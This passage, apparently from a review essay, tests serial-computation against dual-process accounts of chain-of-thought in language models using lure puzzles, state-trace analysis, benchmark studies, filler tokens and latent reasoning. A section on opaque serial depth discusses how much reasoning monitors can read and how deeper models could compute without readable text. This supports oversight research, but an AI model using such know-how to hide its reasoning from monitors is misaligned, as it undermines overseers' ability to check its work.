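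Among dual-process accounts, Gladstone and colleagues define System 2 thinking as improvement with extra computation, which fits any chain of thought that improves the answers. Frankish describes a virtual system made of fast steps that build on one another, and this leads to the same predictions as the serial account about depth, medium and loops. The working-memory definition also leads to those predictions if the chain counts as working memory.

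*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* takes an intermediate position. It treats deliberation as a learned habit of producing a long chain when several answers compete, such as 5 cents and 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, and not as the work of a separate System 2. A supporter of this view would expect a single network to have some ability to detect conflict between answers and switch to a longer chain. Finding this would count against the strict serial account but would not show that the network has a second component.

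An account can also become untestable when its supporters interpret opposite results as evidence for it. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) asked four models about the outcomes of 40 real policies, such as a fine for parents who collected their children late from daycare, which made lateness more common. On the harder questions, which asked for the direction of the effect, a chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy by 26.7 points when the finding matched common expectations and by 13.8 points when it contradicted them. Yanjie He concludes that the models' slow thinking only partly inhibits their intuitions. But a larger gain on the counter-intuitive cases would have looked like successful inhibition, so the result tests the dual-process account only if its supporters predict the direction in advance.

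In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, De Neys (2021) argued that no good evidence decides between single- and dual-process models of human thinking, and that psychologists should drop the question because the answer would not matter to them. Aliya Dewey replied that the question becomes testable if reframed as whether thought processes carry out one or two types of algorithm. De Neys answered in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models* that asking whether deliberation switches on or increases gradually would probably meet the same difficulties. Dewey's version may be easier to pursue with language models, because researchers can record and alter an open model's internal activity in far more detail than a person's.

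### Crossing lures with depth

Most lure items that people find difficult also take several steps, so they cannot separate the first pair of predictions. An experimenter can instead vary the presence of a lure and the number of steps independently, then measure accuracy on the four resulting kinds of item with and without a chain of thought.

| | Sample item | Gain on the serial account | Gain on the dual-process reading |
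|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, no lure | A choir of 20 sings a song in 4 minutes. How long does it take to sing it twice? (8 minutes) | None | None |
| Shallow, lure | A choir of 20 sings a song in 4 minutes. How long does a choir of 40 take? (4 minutes; lure: 2 or 8) | None | Large |
| Deep, no lure | Ana, Ben, Cal, Dia and Eli hold one object each, and Ana has a grey tile. These pairs swap in turn: Ana and Ben, Ben and Eli, Eli and Cal, Cal and Ana, Ana and Dia, Dia and Ben, Ben and Cal, Cal and Dia. Who has the tile? (Dia) | Large | Large, because the task loads working memory |
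| Deep, lure | The same swaps, but Ana starts with her own wedding ring. Who has Ana's ring? (Dia; lure: Ana) | As large as without the lure | Large, and different from the gain without the lure |

The two accounts differ most in the second row. A serial theorist can still explain a gain there by saying the model never learned to use the depth it has, so the experimenter should check that the model can correctly answer, in one pass, the matching item that has no lure.

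Feiman (2023) argues in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* that human experiments that set one process against another reveal little about how either works alone. The two items without a lure also guard against this problem. A model that answers "Ana" to the ring question may be unable to follow eight swaps, or able to follow them but biased toward naming the ring's owner. Its accuracy on the tile question and the share of its wrong answers that name Ana distinguish these two explanations.

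How many steps count as "deep" depends on the model. Eight swaps can be combined in pairs in three levels, which a large network could in principle do in one pass, so the experimenter should use several lengths. The object-swap problems in *SanSi* are a good template. A program generates problems in which the object changes hands exactly $k$ times and adds $k$ irrelevant steps. Without this padding, the last swap on the list would narrow the answer to two people. Prystawski and Goodman suggest another way to add a lure without changing the number of steps. In their row-of-lights task, some lights could be on most of the time, which would make "on" a tempting guess.

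Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute because it is hard to label their questions for intuitiveness or depth. Three people who checked Yanjie He's intuitiveness labels agreed with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels may also not have picked out real lures, since accuracy with the plain prompt was 70% on the counter-intuitive direction questions and 72% on all the direction questions. For depth, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) assigned each of five benchmarks a type of computation and had a separate language model classify individual questions. The kappa was 0.29, against a target of 0.7. Kurtulush relies instead on broad depth classes, which are less sensitive to such disagreements, but a benchmark that mixes deep and shallow questions still blurs the comparison.

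### State-trace analysis

If the chain helps deep items more than lure items, psychologists would call the difference a dissociation, which they have often taken as evidence of two processes. State-trace analysis is a stricter test of whether a single underlying variable could have produced all the results.

The numbers below are invented. They show the accuracy of one model on deep items without a lure and on shallow lure items.

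| Condition (invented data) | Deep items | Lure items |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 20% | 60% |
| Chain of 50 tokens | 35% | 72% |
| Chain of 200 tokens | 60% | 85% |
| Chain of 1,000 tokens | 85% | 95% |
| No chain, with a warning about trick questions | 22% | 90% |

The longest chain raises accuracy by 65 points on deep items but only 35 on lure items. But if accuracy is an S-shaped (logistic) function of some variable inside the model, the same increase in that variable can raise one score from 50% to 73% and another from 88% to 95%. So the unequal gains might come from one variable that improves equally on both kinds of item.

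State-trace analysis therefore uses only the order of the conditions. Let $\theta_i$ be the value of the single variable in condition $i$, and let $x_i = f(\theta_i)$ and $y_i = g(\theta_i)$ be the scores on the two kinds of item. If $f$ and $g$ can rise or stay level but never fall, then for any two conditions

$$(x_i - x_j)(y_i - y_j) \ge 0.$$

In words, the prediction is that no change of condition improves one score and worsens the other, so a plot of $y$ against $x$ should put all the points on one rising curve. The first four rows of the table fit this prediction, but the warning condition does not. Going from the warning to the 50-token chain raises the score on deep items from 22% to 35% and lowers the score on lure items from 90% to 72%. Real data are noisy, so experimenters need a statistical test to check whether such a reversal is larger than chance would produce.

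Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this test to 16 data sets from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited as evidence for two types of processing. Many of the papers did not report how much individual results varied, so the tests relied on assumed values. Six of the 16 tests pointed to more than one variable when the assumed variation was optimistically small, and none did at two larger but plausible values. The syllogism experiment with a time limit, described earlier, was among the results that one variable could explain. However, it had only four conditions, and Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that such small designs may miss a real second variable.

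An extension called signed difference analysis can test models with several variables. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, applied it to experiments in which people judged either how plausible an argument's conclusion was or whether it strictly followed. They rejected every testable model with two dimensions of argument strength. The one model that fitted all the data had a single dimension of strength and a separate threshold for each kind of judgment. People might therefore use the same sense of an argument's strength for both judgments, but require more strength to call an argument valid than to call its conclusion plausible.

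The basic test cannot settle how many systems there are, whether it produces one curve or several. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, point out that two variables can produce a single curve if the experiment never varies them separately. If a longer chain always brings both more steps and more monitoring, the first four rows above would look as they do. More than one curve means either several variables or a score that sometimes falls when its underlying variable rises. Dunn and colleagues add that no statistical procedure can count systems until "system" is suitably defined. They were replying to Gregory Ashby's criticism of the method, but they agree with him on this point. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, likewise conclude that the method counts the parameters that vary and cannot show how many systems there are.

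Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-trace analysis*, give an example close to the present case. They simulated a simple recurrent network, an early kind of neural network that feeds its previous internal state back into its next step, and varied only its learning rate. The plots showed more than one curve, even though the network was a single system.

Language models give a further reason for caution, because the serial account already involves more than one resource. A chain adds depth, but a model also needs width and the knowledge stored in its weights. Extra steps won't produce the date of a battle that the model never learned. A small model with a long chain might therefore beat a large model without one on swap problems and lose to it on history questions. This would give a two-dimensional plot without any second system. In the table above, the warning might have changed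 how the model read the question while its depth stayed the same.

An experimenter can reduce this problem by using one model throughout and putting all the necessary facts in the question. She can also add a third kind of task, since Ashby and Bamber extend the method to any number of tasks. With one deep task, one wide task and one with lures, she could test whether explaining the results requires a third variable beyond depth and width. If that variable mostly affected the lure items, it would be a reasonable candidate for monitoring, though she would still have to find out what it was.

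### Confounds

Models may have seen the test items during training. In Kurtulush's experiments, the largest model scored about 95% on a set of science questions without a chain, and Kurtulush warns that such scores may come from memory rather than shallow computation. The problem is worse for famous lure items, whose answers appear widely online. Some models make so few errors on these items that a chain has almost none to reduce. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), in which models answered as simulated people, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tempting answer once in 2,400 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave it on either of two lure tests, although people did on 41% of the questions in one of them.

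In the same study, turning off chain of thought removed most of the tempting answers that Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave. This is the opposite of the usual effect, perhaps because imitating a fallible person takes some reasoning.

Changing the numbers in a known puzzle may not be enough to make a new lure item. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) requires such an item to have an obvious wrong answer, a single right answer that reflection can reach, and a substantive difference from published items. Memory can also create a lure. If the bat-and-ball puzzle is changed so that the bat costs one dollar, rather than one dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 10 cents, but a model that recalls the original puzzle may answer 5 cents.

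In the condition without a chain, experimenters usually force a short answer, which makes the results harder to interpret. Kurtulush allowed 32 tokens on most benchmarks, which permits up to 32 passes rather than one. The greater worry is that models trained to explain themselves may do badly when they have to answer abruptly, for reasons unrelated to depth. Kurtulush replies that models still scored 68% to 95% on multiple-choice questions under the same limit. This shows that 32 tokens are enough to name a letter, but not that the models are equally practised at giving the bare result of a calculation. If they are not, the gain from a chain will seem to depend on depth when it depends partly on habit. Training a copy of the model to give short answers on all the tasks would help separate the two effects.

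Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model adds another confound, because reinforcement learning may make each step more reliable as well as making chains longer. Phrases such as "wait" could become more common without any real checking, and a model could check its work without using them. A cleaner comparison tests the same model, with the same weights, with and without its chain. An experimenter can also give the ordinary model the first half of a reasoning model's chain and let it finish. If it then does as well as the reasoning model, training probably changed mainly how chains begin, but if it does worse, training probably improved the steps too.

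## Which tasks gain from a written chain, and how much length matters

If a chain of thought works by adding depth, it should help on tasks with many dependent steps and do little for other tasks, even those with a tempting wrong answer. The results of the largest early survey of where chains help are close to this pattern. The survey appeared in September 2024, the same month as OpenAI's o1.

### Mathematics, logic and the equals sign

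Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a request for an immediate answer, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, the chain raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, by 12.3 points on mathematics and by 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.1 without the chain and 56.8 with it.

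They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and got the same result. The gain reached 66.9 points on the school math problems of GSM8K and 41.6 points on the competition problems of MATH, but there was little or no gain on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

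Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system, so 12 × 4 counts although it takes only one step. Some datasets outside mathematics do involve several steps. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from different texts, and chains didn't help on them at all. On StrategyQA, whose questions break down into sub-questions, 10 of the 14 models gained, but the gains were small. The serial account could explain these results if two or three lookups fit into a single pass, but nobody measured how many lookups these models could manage.

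A further experiment is more useful for comparing the two accounts because it separates planning a solution from carrying it out. The models first translated each problem into a short Python program or a set of logical formulas. In one condition they then answered immediately, in another they worked through the plan step by step, and in a third ordinary software ran it. On many datasets, having the plan accounted for little of the gain from chain of thought, while working through it accounted for most. The software usually did better than the models' step-by-step work.

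Turning a word problem into a formal plan is highly deliberate, so if chains helped by engaging deliberation, the plan alone should have produced much of the benefit. On the serial account, the benefit should come from computing intermediate results and writing them down. A dual-process theorist can reply that executing a plan also uses working memory in people, and that mathematics and logic are where Type 2 processing would be expected to matter. The datasets also contained few shallow questions with a lure, which is where the accounts disagree. The survey therefore fits the serial account better, but it clearly counts against only the view that deliberation improves every task that involves reasoning.

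### What changed with reasoning models

Repeating the 2024 comparison on current models would show little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that models now write out steps unasked, so both the prompt that requests a chain and the one that doesn't may produce one. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Meincke and colleagues that prompts requesting a chain help reasoning models very little. A better test is to switch the chain on and off within one model, which many recent models allow.

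Comparisons between thinking and answering immediately have mostly confirmed the split by type of task:

- *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises OptimalThinkingBench, a 2025 benchmark, as showing gains on algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, and little or none in 72 other domains.
- In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models had to judge other models' replies. On reasoning examples, 16.58% came out right only with thinking on and 1.72% only with it off. On routine chat, both modes were right 93.43% of the time.
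- *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on the letters of a text. Gemma4-31B did equally well in both modes on the easier ones, and Qwen3.6-27B did worse with thinking on when it had to recognise palindromes.

The palindrome result fits the serial account, since a circuit can compare all the pairs of letters at once (first with last, second with second-last and so on). But the models already had near-perfect scores, so a chain had little room to help. In the judging study, hard chat examples gained a lot from thinking, though nothing about them suggests long calculations. This result fits the dual-process reading better. If the examples are hard because the worse reply looks better at first, they are a kind of lure item.

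*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested ordinary and reasoning models on puzzles whose complexity could be controlled. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on simple puzzles, reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium complexity, and both failed on the most complex ones. The serial account predicts the first two results and can explain the third if each step may go wrong. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model completes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. A dual-process theorist would explain a tired person's mistakes in much the same way, so the failure on the most complex puzzles doesn't help to choose between the accounts.

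The newer studies also find that reasoning lowers performance on some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues picked six tasks on which deliberation makes people worse, and chains made models worse on three of them. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that more reasoning effort lowers accuracy on questions about what people believe and want, often because the model abandons a correct first answer. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), models had to predict which wrong answer students choose most often. A thinking version was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for an ordinary version, although thinking helped slightly on a more abstract question about the same exercises.

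In the task about students, naming the most popular mistake means producing the lure on purpose, and a dual-process theorist would expect immediate answers to be good at that. On the serial account, a task that needs no depth should gain nothing from a chain, but there is no particular reason to expect a loss. Explaining a loss takes a further assumption, for example that a chain puts material into the text that later passes then follow, or that putting some kinds of knowledge into words loses part of it. The overlap with tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate supports the dual-process side, but only modestly, since it held for three of the six tasks chosen to test for it.

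### Lure items answered without a chain

The accounts differ most on shallow questions with a lure. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), the published version of the puzzle study described earlier, used four kinds of item with 50 questions each. The examples below come from a preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023). The last column shows how often GPT-3 was right without help, and then after seeing some solved questions of the same kind.

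| Example | Tempting answer | Right answer | GPT-3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rice cooker and a food processor cost $200. The processor costs $40 more. What does the rice cooker cost? | $160 | $80 | 0%, then 78% after 30 examples |
| 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms. How long do 5 cleaners take for 5 rooms? | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2%, then 92% after 2 |
| A patch of moss doubles daily and covers a rock in 264 days. When did it cover half? | 132 days | 263 days | 12%, then 92% after 7 |
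| Where on their bodies do whales have their gills? | On the sides of the head | Whales have no gills | 18%, then over 64% after 10 |

On the three kinds of puzzle with numbers, people gave the right answer 38% of the time and the tempting wrong one 55% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 was right on 59% and ChatGPT-4 on 96%, nearly always after writing out some working. When the researchers suppressed the working, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's fell to the 88% reported earlier, still more than twice the human rate, and its tempting wrong answers rose from none to 10%, so the working had made a difference on a minority of items.

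Questions like the one about whales are the study's closest match to shallow lure items, since they involve no arithmetic and depend on one fact. GPT-3 gave the lure answer to 72% of them, and the researchers confirmed afterwards that it had the relevant knowledge. Telling it to think carefully and look for invalid assumptions raised its correct answers from 18% to 54%. The gain fits a dual-process account, but the instruction also names the kind of mistake to look for, and a hint can help without any written steps. ChatGPT-4 got 88% of these questions right without the hint.

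These results show that a model can resist a lure without writing out its deliberation. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the later models have better intuitions, much as De Neys argues for people. This is a reasonable reading, but it removes the dual-process account's distinctive prediction, because a model with good intuitions doesn't need a chain on lure items. Alternatively, the model might deliberate silently within a pass, but Kosinski rejected this when he told Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, that the models lack "internal reasoning loops".

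The less impressive explanation is memory. Two solved examples raised GPT-3's score from 2% to 92% on the puzzle about cleaners, where repeating the stated time is always right. Many similar puzzles in the training data could have helped ChatGPT in the same way. Hagendorff and colleagues accept that some models may have solved the more schematic items like this, but they think it less likely for the questions with false assumptions, which vary much more.

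The wording of the request for a chain also mattered. In the preprint, GPT-3 still gave the tempting number on 70.7% of the puzzles after "Let's think step by step". In the published study, it did so on 29% with the algebra prompt described earlier. The comparison is rough because the two versions scored the model slightly differently. But if any chain engaged a process that monitors for errors, the two prompts should have given more similar results, so it seems to matter which steps the model writes.

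Hagendorff and Fabi also removed the lure from the puzzles. Without the "more than" phrase, GPT-3 solved every question of the first kind, and its accuracy on the other two kinds rose to 86% and 98%. So the wording caused the errors, but removing the phrase also shortens the rice-cooker question to a single subtraction.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to the previous section's design, which varies lures and depth independently. Sprague and colleagues compared kinds of task, and *The Illusion of Thinking* varied complexity without lures. Hagendorff and colleagues used lures without varying depth. Their models are also three years old, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gives the tempting answer to questions like theirs.

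*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) more recently tested something like a lure. It measured how Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B weigh sources, with thinking on and off, when some sources contained statistics that could not be true. In either mode, the score that each model's responses gave a source differed by no more than 0.03 between impossible and valid statistics. Noticing an impossible number takes little serial depth, so the serial account does not predict a gain from the chain, but the strict dual-process account does. A defender of the dual-process account would have to say that the chains contained no checking of the numbers, which someone could test by reading the chains.

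### Erasing, cutting and shuffling chains

Comparing models with and without a chain doesn't show which part of the chain helps. He et al. studied this on real benchmarks, using MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and two years of the AIME. They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Each model finished its chain, which could run to thousands of tokens. The researchers then altered the chain, closed it and made the model answer immediately.

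Erasing the chain lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by between 0.52 and 0.60, where 1 is a perfect score. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the two AIME exams by 0.82 and 0.69. Accuracy on MATH-500 without the chain was between 0.13 and 0.33. Larger models solved more problems without it, but the share of accuracy that depended on the chain did not shrink. The same thing happened in versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained with a random reward, so the dependence does not come from rewarding correct answers.

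Both accounts predict this loss and, as with the counting task described earlier, it does not show that the problems need depth.

The table shows the fraction of 2024 AIME problems for which Qwen3-32B's chain already contained the right answer at the point where it was cut short.

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Right answer already written |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| First 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
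| First 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

At each cut, accuracy was slightly below the share of problems whose answer had already appeared in the chain. When the answer had not yet appeared, the model apparently could seldom finish the work in its few remaining tokens. These are totals, so they do not prove that the solved problems were the ones whose answer had appeared, and a short number can also appear in a chain by accident. The result counts against the idea that the opening of a chain helps by switching the model into a better mode, since a quarter of a long chain should be plenty for that. It is compatible with a dual-process theory that treats deliberation as work that takes time, but that theory makes the same prediction as the serial account.

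Shuffling the sentences of the finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045 in the four models. This doesn't show that the order of reasoning is unimportant, because the model had already written the steps in order, each with the earlier ones in view. After the shuffle, it only had to find the sentence that states the answer. One of the versions with further reinforcement learning lost more, falling from 0.782 to 0.690.

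Shuffling individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as leaving the chain empty, reducing it to 0.000 on the AIME and 0.333 on MATH-500, although the right answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the scrambled chains. He and colleagues explain that putting tokens back in order is serial work, which the final pass cannot do. But their two transformers with identical chains showed that a loss after shuffling may reflect only how a model reads unfamiliar text.

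### Forcing a chain to be longer or shorter

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, notes that wrong answers often come after longer chains than right ones. Hard problems produce both long chains and mistakes, so an experimenter has to set the length to measure its effect.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced a simple way to control the length of a chain. To shorten a chain, the software inserts the marker that ends it and asks for an answer. To lengthen one, the software replaces that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model produces it, and the model carries on. They tested this on a Qwen model they had further trained on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), accuracy rose with length and kept rising "to some extent" when the software prevented the model from stopping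 two, four and six times.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) extended the same curve to much longer chains, using three small models distilled from R1. In one case accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as it grew to 15,980. The same rise and fall appeared on all three sets of mathematics problems. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?* (Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul) retried the method on more models and found that it helps only in some cases.

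Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the initial rise is an illusion. They picture the model's answers as spread around a point at distance $d$ from the right one, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the reward as a bell curve of variance $\sigma_r^2$ around the right answer. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma^2+\sigma_r^2)}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma^2+\sigma_r^2)}\right),$$

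which is largest when $\sigma^2 = d^2 - \sigma_r^2$. More spread helps until then, because some answers land near the target by luck, and hurts afterwards. They measured the variety of answers in the smallest model and found that it did grow with each added "Wait". But the formula holds $d$ fixed, so it assumes that thinking never brings the model closer to the answer, which is the point in dispute. It can describe the curve without showing that the rise involved no real work.

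They recommend dividing the same number of tokens among several independent chains and taking a vote, which gave up to 22% higher accuracy at a budget of 16,000 tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues had reported that lengthening one chain beats voting. However, the votes in their plot came from the Qwen model before its extra training, so the plot compares different models as well as different ways of using tokens. The results may not conflict, since on the serial account voting helps only once each chain is long enough to finish.

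*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that accuracy started to fall at a chain length of about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet. With longer chains, several models got worse on small grids but better on the largest, eight by eight. Both findings seem to fit the serial account's second prediction, that longer problems need more written steps.

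There is a duller explanation. Suppose each extra round of "Wait" turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability $q$ and a wrong one into a right one with probability $r$. If the accuracy is $a$ before the round, afterwards it is

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)\,r,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $a < r/(q+r)$. With $q = 0.05$ and $r = 0.10$ the turning point is two thirds. A model that starts at 87% on easy problems drops to 84%, and one that starts at 40% on hard problems climbs to 44%, with identical behaviour per round and no reference to depth at all. Such reversals do occur. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes models that revise correct intermediate answers into wrong ones, and separates this harm from chains that are merely too long.

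A fall in accuracy is hard for both accounts to explain in their strict forms, but it refutes neither. On the serial-computation account, extra depth cannot in itself make a problem harder, since the last pass could ignore whatever came after the answer. A dual-process theorist who holds that deliberation corrects intuition must explain why it so often undoes a correct result. Both sides can appeal to the explanations given earlier, accumulated mistakes and overthinking, but neither account predicts the length at which the decline should start.

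Testing the second prediction requires knowing the number of dependent steps beforehand. Few benchmarks provide that number, but the rotation problems of He and colleagues do. When they capped the Qwen3 models' chains at different lengths, the chains helped only at caps of 512 tokens or more, and even under the largest cap, Qwen3-32B's accuracy had fallen to 0.075 by the time the lists reached 12 rotations. A chain with a fixed cap thus helped less as the problem grew. But the models also went through the clock-hand lists one element at a time, so the chain length they needed reflects their procedure and is little evidence of the task's depth.

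## Computing in steps without readable text

If a chain of thought helps because it adds serial steps, the steps should still help when nobody can read them. This idea underlies the third and fourth predictions, that the form of the intermediate results should not matter and that extra layers or loops should be able to replace the chain.

### Filler tokens

The crudest way to remove the words from a chain of thought is to replace them with dots. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, and accuracy fell. Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers can use such filler tokens instead of a chain, but only after suitable training. Jang and colleagues, who describe both results, then tested filler tokens on models that had not been trained to use them.

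Researchers added between 16 and 8,192 copies of one character, such as a full stop or a dash, just before the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions, then read the model's probabilities for the options after a single pass. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 percentage points, while a 32-billion-parameter model gained far less, though steadily. Beyond about 1,000 added tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, roughly what guessing gives with four options. The 12.4-point gain was the best result among many combinations of character and number, so luck probably contributed.

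Any benefit from filler must come from extra parallel computation, since the model processes all the filler in one pass. Adding 500 dots to a 100-token question gives the model 500 more vectors, each of which can collect information from the question and process it. The number of comparisons in one round of attention rises from 5,050 to 180,300. But a result that layer 5 computes at one dot can only influence layer 6 and above, so the longest sequence of dependent steps still passes through the layers only once.

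The clearest gain from filler in a large model comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which experimenters appended the numbers from 1 to $N$ to each question and told Astra to answer immediately. Astra scored 77.1% on competition mathematics without filler. The gain was 2.1 points with 10 numbers, 9.5 with 100 and 12.4 with 500, which removed about half of the errors Astra made without filler. The gain stopped growing after that and was 11.6 points with 1,000 numbers.

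Other tasks gained little. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose by 3.7 points with 500 numbers, and several tasks were already close to 100%. On a numerical test of strategic reasoning, Astra's score fell by 14.2 points with ten numbers. The experimenters had also added a sentence about the filler to the instructions, which may have caused some of these changes. It cannot explain the whole gain in mathematics, because that gain grew with the amount of filler.

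Filler carries no intermediate results when it enters the network, so on the strict serial account it shouldn't help with a deep problem. Astra's gain therefore suggests that some competition problems need more parallel computation, such as working through several cases or approaches at once. A written chain also allows more parallel computation, which may account for part of its gain on mathematics. The result is also hard to explain if the gain comes from the reasoning expressed in words, since a list of numbers from 1 to 500 doesn't express any.

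### Measuring the depth between readable tokens

The Google DeepMind paper *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* introduces *opaque serial depth*, a measure of how much serial computation a model can do without readable text. It is the length of the longest computation between two points that people can read, such as two tokens. The paper treats the model as a circuit whose gates either combine two numbers, such as by adding them, or apply a function to one number. Adding $n$ numbers then takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ levels, because the circuit adds them in pairs.

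A tiny network shows how the count works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, and the hidden units then replace a negative total with zero. In the first hidden layer there is one input and so nothing to add, which leaves one level for the multiplication and one for the replacement. Each unit in the next layer has four inputs, so it needs one level to multiply, two to add and one to replace. The output needs one level to multiply and two to add:

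$$(1 + 1) + (1 + 2 + 1) + (1 + 2) = 9.$$

The network performs 47 operations, but with enough hardware it could finish in nine ticks of the clock.

The DeepMind researchers did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Depth for a text of $T$ tokens | Depth at the longest text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8 \log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
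| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10 \log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16 \log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Under these formulas, filler adds little depth. For the smallest model, adding 500 dots to a 100-token question raises the depth from about 4,423 to 4,444. If the model instead writes a 500-token chain, the longest sequence of steps from the question to the answer grows to about 2.2 million, although there are never more than 4,444 steps between one token and the next.

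All these figures are upper bounds, because finding a circuit of depth 4,490 that does the same job as a model proves only that the model's depth is at most 4,490. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably intractable. The researchers' software, which skips some shortcuts that a person would notice, gives results about 28% higher than the hand calculations.

The choice of gates matters even more. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One gate can then multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and apply a function to the total. In their count for Gemma 3 1B, each of the 22 layers that attend to a window of 512 tokens has depth 73, each of the 4 layers that attend to the whole text has depth 79, and choosing the output token takes 32 more:

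$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954.$$

The same model thus has a depth of 4,490 by one convention and 1,954 by the other. Neither number means much alone. Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommend that companies that keep their model designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

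$$L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the size of the vectors adds only 4 per layer, or about 5% for a model like Gemma 3 1B. This helps explain why models have grown much larger without becoming much deeper. Across open models, depth has risen with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a pass, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. Among open models that write chains of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

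Their measure is meant to show how much of a model's reasoning people could in principle read. Serial work that doesn't fit between two tokens has to go through the chain, where a person or a monitoring program can look at it. As the depth between tokens grows, the model can do more of the work without producing readable text. A low depth doesn't guarantee an understandable chain, because Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned it by imitating material that people can understand, even if ordinary reinforcement learning later leaves the chain garbled.

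### Vectors and loops in place of written steps

Filler removes the intermediate results along with the words, so a cleaner test of the third prediction keeps the results and changes only their form. Hao and colleagues did this with Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). Instead of choosing a token, Coconut feeds the model's final vector back into the bottom layer as if it were the next token.

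A vector can carry much more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, whereas a vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers has room for 16,000. A single latent step can therefore hold many partial results at once.

Looped transformers also pass on vectors instead of tokens, but for all positions at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* shows that both Coconut and looped transformers have an advantage over written chains on problems that divide into parallel branches. TC$^k$ is like TC⁰, except that circuit depth may grow as $(\log n)^k$ with input length $n$. With $(\log n)^k$ latent steps, a model can solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$, while a written chain of the same length can solve only problems in TC$^{k-1}$. The proof lets the vectors grow with the problem and uses a different model for each input length, so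 it doesn't guarantee the same advantage for a model of fixed size.

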